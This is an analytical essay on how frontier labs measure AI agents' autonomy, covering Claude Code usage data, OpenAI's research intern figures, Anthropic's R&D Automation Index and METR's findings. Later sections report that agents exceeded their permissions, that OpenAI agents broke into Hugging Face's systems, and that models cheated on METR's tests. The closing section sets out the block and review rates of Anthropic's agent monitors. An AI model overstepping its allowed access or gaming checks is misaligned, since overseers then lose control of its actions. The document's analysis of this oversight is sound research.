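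The smooth curve is good evidence that ability wasn't the only cause, but it doesn't show that ability grew smoothly. Users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, so even a sudden improvement could change use gradually. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and presumably the models hadn't got worse. Anthropic says the number of users doubled by mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work.

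Turn length is also weak evidence of an overhang. A turn can last 45 minutes because the agent is doing difficult work or because it is making no progress. Anthropic contrasts its longest turns with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, but acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable, since METR measures how long tasks take humans.

Anthropic's data on its own staff's use of Claude Code are more informative. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the staff had only come to trust the agent more, we would expect fewer interventions but not more success. However, they may also have learned to write better instructions, and Claude itself classified which tasks were hard and which had succeeded.

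### Why people step in

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action, but the user can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each step in advance and watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. Their agents look more autonomous than new users' agents when autonomy is measured by how few steps users approve in advance, but less autonomous when it is measured by how rarely users interrupt. Both differences could appear even if the two groups used the same model.

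Many of the reasons for stopping have little to do with reasoning. These are the most common ones, as classified by Claude.

| Why Claude stops | Share | Why people interrupt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude is slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
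| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They have enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They want to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

A better reasoner might need fewer corrections, but it couldn't deduce a password or know which of two reasonable designs the user prefers. Even an agent that reasoned perfectly would need some help, so the total number of interventions is higher than the number needed to make up for poor reasoning.

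On the most complex tasks, Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often as it does on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupt it. This could mean that it recognises when it is unsure, although Anthropic warns that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. Asking a question also ends the agent's turn, so an agent that asks when it should will look less autonomous than one that guesses.

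### OpenAI's automated research intern

AI research is usually less clearly defined than programming. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal it set the previous autumn of building an automated research intern. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

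OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment still adds a workday to the total.

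An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose for tasks of various lengths. But a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours.

Suppose agents attempted 100 of these tasks and completed 60, 32 of them after a person stepped in. The agents completed only 28 tasks alone, but they might have completed some of the other 32 without help, so if the interventions did no harm, the success rate without help would be between 28% and 60%. To narrow that range, OpenAI would have to withhold help on a random sample of tasks and measure how many the agents still complete.

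OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents failed more often on those tasks, the published success rates are too high.

The blogger Ramez Naam is much less impressed by the trend. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he concludes that the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without help 80% of the time stayed near 15 minutes. The rise in overall success rates doesn't contradict this, because those rates include tasks on which people helped. Agents could have raised them by making better use of corrections, without doing any better on their own.

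The horizon may also look flat because researchers tend to give their agents harder work as the agents improve, whereas METR gives successive models the same tasks. Two jobs may each take an engineer 15 minutes even though one is a routine change and the other requires knowledge of an unusual internal system. A shift towards jobs of the second kind could hide a real improvement in the agents.

An 80% horizon is also sensitive to failures on short tasks. Agents can fail these because the request was vague or they lacked access to a file, which has little to do with how well they reason. METR's tests come with clear instructions, which probably explains part of the gap between Naam's figure and the four hours METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview.

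### Who plans the research

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Agents did more work in every phase in August than in January, but high-level planning still made up very little of their output.

OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a plan may fit on one page while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. Planning would make up only a small share of the agents' tokens even if they did all of it, so a small share doesn't show that they can do research but can't plan it.

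OpenAI reports that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. This may be because agents make poor decisions, or because the company wants people to be responsible for such decisions. A useful test would be to have agents and researchers propose experiments for the same project, run all of them, and compare the results without knowing who proposed which.

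### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a different measure, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. The index rates pieces of work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the most important levels as follows.

| Level | Who does the work |
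|---|---|
| AL0 | People, with no AI involvement |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large portions under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI does everything, from identifying the problem to putting the solution into use |

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

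A person still supervises at AL4, so the 26% figure doesn't measure how much research Claude could do unsupervised. The level also depends partly on how people choose to work. The same model may move from AL3 to AL4 if a researcher gives it one general instruction instead of detailed ones.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, drawing on Slack messages and other internal records. These records can leave out a lot of human help. For example, an engineer may write that Claude built a data pipeline without mentioning the six corrections it needed. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, and that the industry has no standard method.

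A company's own figures can also understate progress. METR compared a public risk report that Anthropic released in August with internal data and found that the report understated how much research had sped up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### A jump or a threshold

A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months looks sudden, but steady progress could produce it. Suppose that the amount Claude can do varies from task to task along a bell curve, and that the whole curve moves up by the same amount every month. Only tasks above a fixed threshold count as "led" by Claude. If the share starts at 1% in February and reaches 26% in August, it goes through these values:

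| Month | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|
| February | 1% |
| March | 2% |
| April | 4% |
| May | 7% |
| June | 11% |
| July | 18% |
| August | 26% |

The share rises by one percentage point in the first month and by eight in the last, even though the underlying improvement is the same. At first, only a few unusually easy tasks are near the threshold. Later, the middle of the curve, where tasks are most concentrated, approaches the threshold, so the same improvement moves many more tasks across it. Exact-match scoring similarly made gradual progress in arithmetic look sudden.

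In the example, the curve moves by about 1.7 standard deviations, a large change for six months, so the threshold alone didn't create the rise. Slightly generous ratings can't explain it either. If the August ratings were too high by a fifth of a standard deviation, the true share would be about 20%, still far above 1%.

A real jump between releases is also possible, since Anthropic released several stronger models during those months. Monthly figures for every level would help settle the question. If a new model caused a jump, work should suddenly move up at several levels soon after staff got access, whereas steady progress would move work through the levels one after another. Either way, the index can't show a jump across scale.

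### Good engineering and rejected research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors, acting as outside judges, rejected both resulting papers. The researchers repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result, so the problem doesn't seem to be specific to one company's model.

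The original authors had already answered the questions themselves, which may have made them hard to please, but they also knew best where such a project could go wrong. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but they show that agents can complete all the engineering and still produce research that experts won't accept.

Repeating existing research is much easier for models. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced about 20% of results in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. Someone else had already chosen the question, designed the experiment and judged the outcome worth publishing, so most of the planning was done.

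Engineering projects can be much longer and still go well. In 2026, agents working under one engineer ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days. Porting means rewriting a working program for another language or system, so the old version shows what the new one should do, and the engineer can run the same tests on both. The agents had to plan and carry out a lot of work, but they didn't have to decide what would count as a good result.

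The contrast fits METR's results, in which models did best on tasks with clear instructions and automatic checks. It suggests that the length of a project is a poor guide to how much help an agent needs. An agent may need more help with a two-day study with a badly chosen question than with an 11-day port. But an engineer was in charge of the port throughout, and without a count of the engineer's corrections, we can't tell how far the agents could have got alone.

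### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026, found that people still did the most important work. According to passages quoted by Zvi, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

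The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Yet METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast as before.

Part of the explanation may be that people are bad at judging this. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) argued that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The later figure of 12 came from informal polls and interviews, so the same doubts apply.

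But the two numbers could both be right. If AI makes a share $a$ of the work $k$ times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the total speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a/k}$$

With $k = 12$ and $a = 0.55$, this gives $S \approx 2$. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster, the whole project goes only about twice as fast, because the other 45% takes as long as before. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only about 2.2 times as fast.

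The example is simplified, since some research also has to wait for computers to finish experiments, and METR's estimate covers a whole year while the 12-fold figure describes the latest model. Still, it shows why an agent can be extremely productive at most of its tasks without being close to doing research alone. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck.

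### A capable model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it had permission to do. As with the agent that cancels the hotel, the problem was not that the model couldn't finish its work.

A score for finished tasks can hide this problem. If an agent completes a job by using a system it was told to leave alone, a check of the result alone counts that as a success. The cheating in METR's tests posed a similar difficulty. A company deciding how much freedom to give an agent therefore has to record how the agent worked, as well as whether it finished.

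Greater ability can be a reason to give a model less freedom. In July, after agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it restricted GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, to more secure research environments because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and OpenAI's researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models. A measure of autonomy based on how much Astra was running would have fallen sharply, although the model hadn't lost any ability.

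Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that around the time OpenAI announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

### How closely people watch

The companies' records also show that people sometimes supervise agents less closely on harder work. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic thinks this is partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The figures are based on Claude's judgement and probably overstate human involvement, because Claude sometimes saw a person where there was none.

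Most of these actions could do little harm, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But even a low rate can produce many cases when agents take a great many actions. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked each action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, this comes to over 21,000 blocked, or nearly 700 a day.

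A second automatic system reviews records of the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 records, or one to two in every thousand, and passes about 50 of those on to people. So through this system, people see only about one in every one to two million records.

These figures don't show whether the agents should have that much freedom. Some of the blocked decisions may have been harmless, and the rate would also be low if the monitor missed most bad actions. To judge the agents, someone has to check a sample of the decisions the monitor allowed. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators with about as much access as its own risk teams, who could do this.
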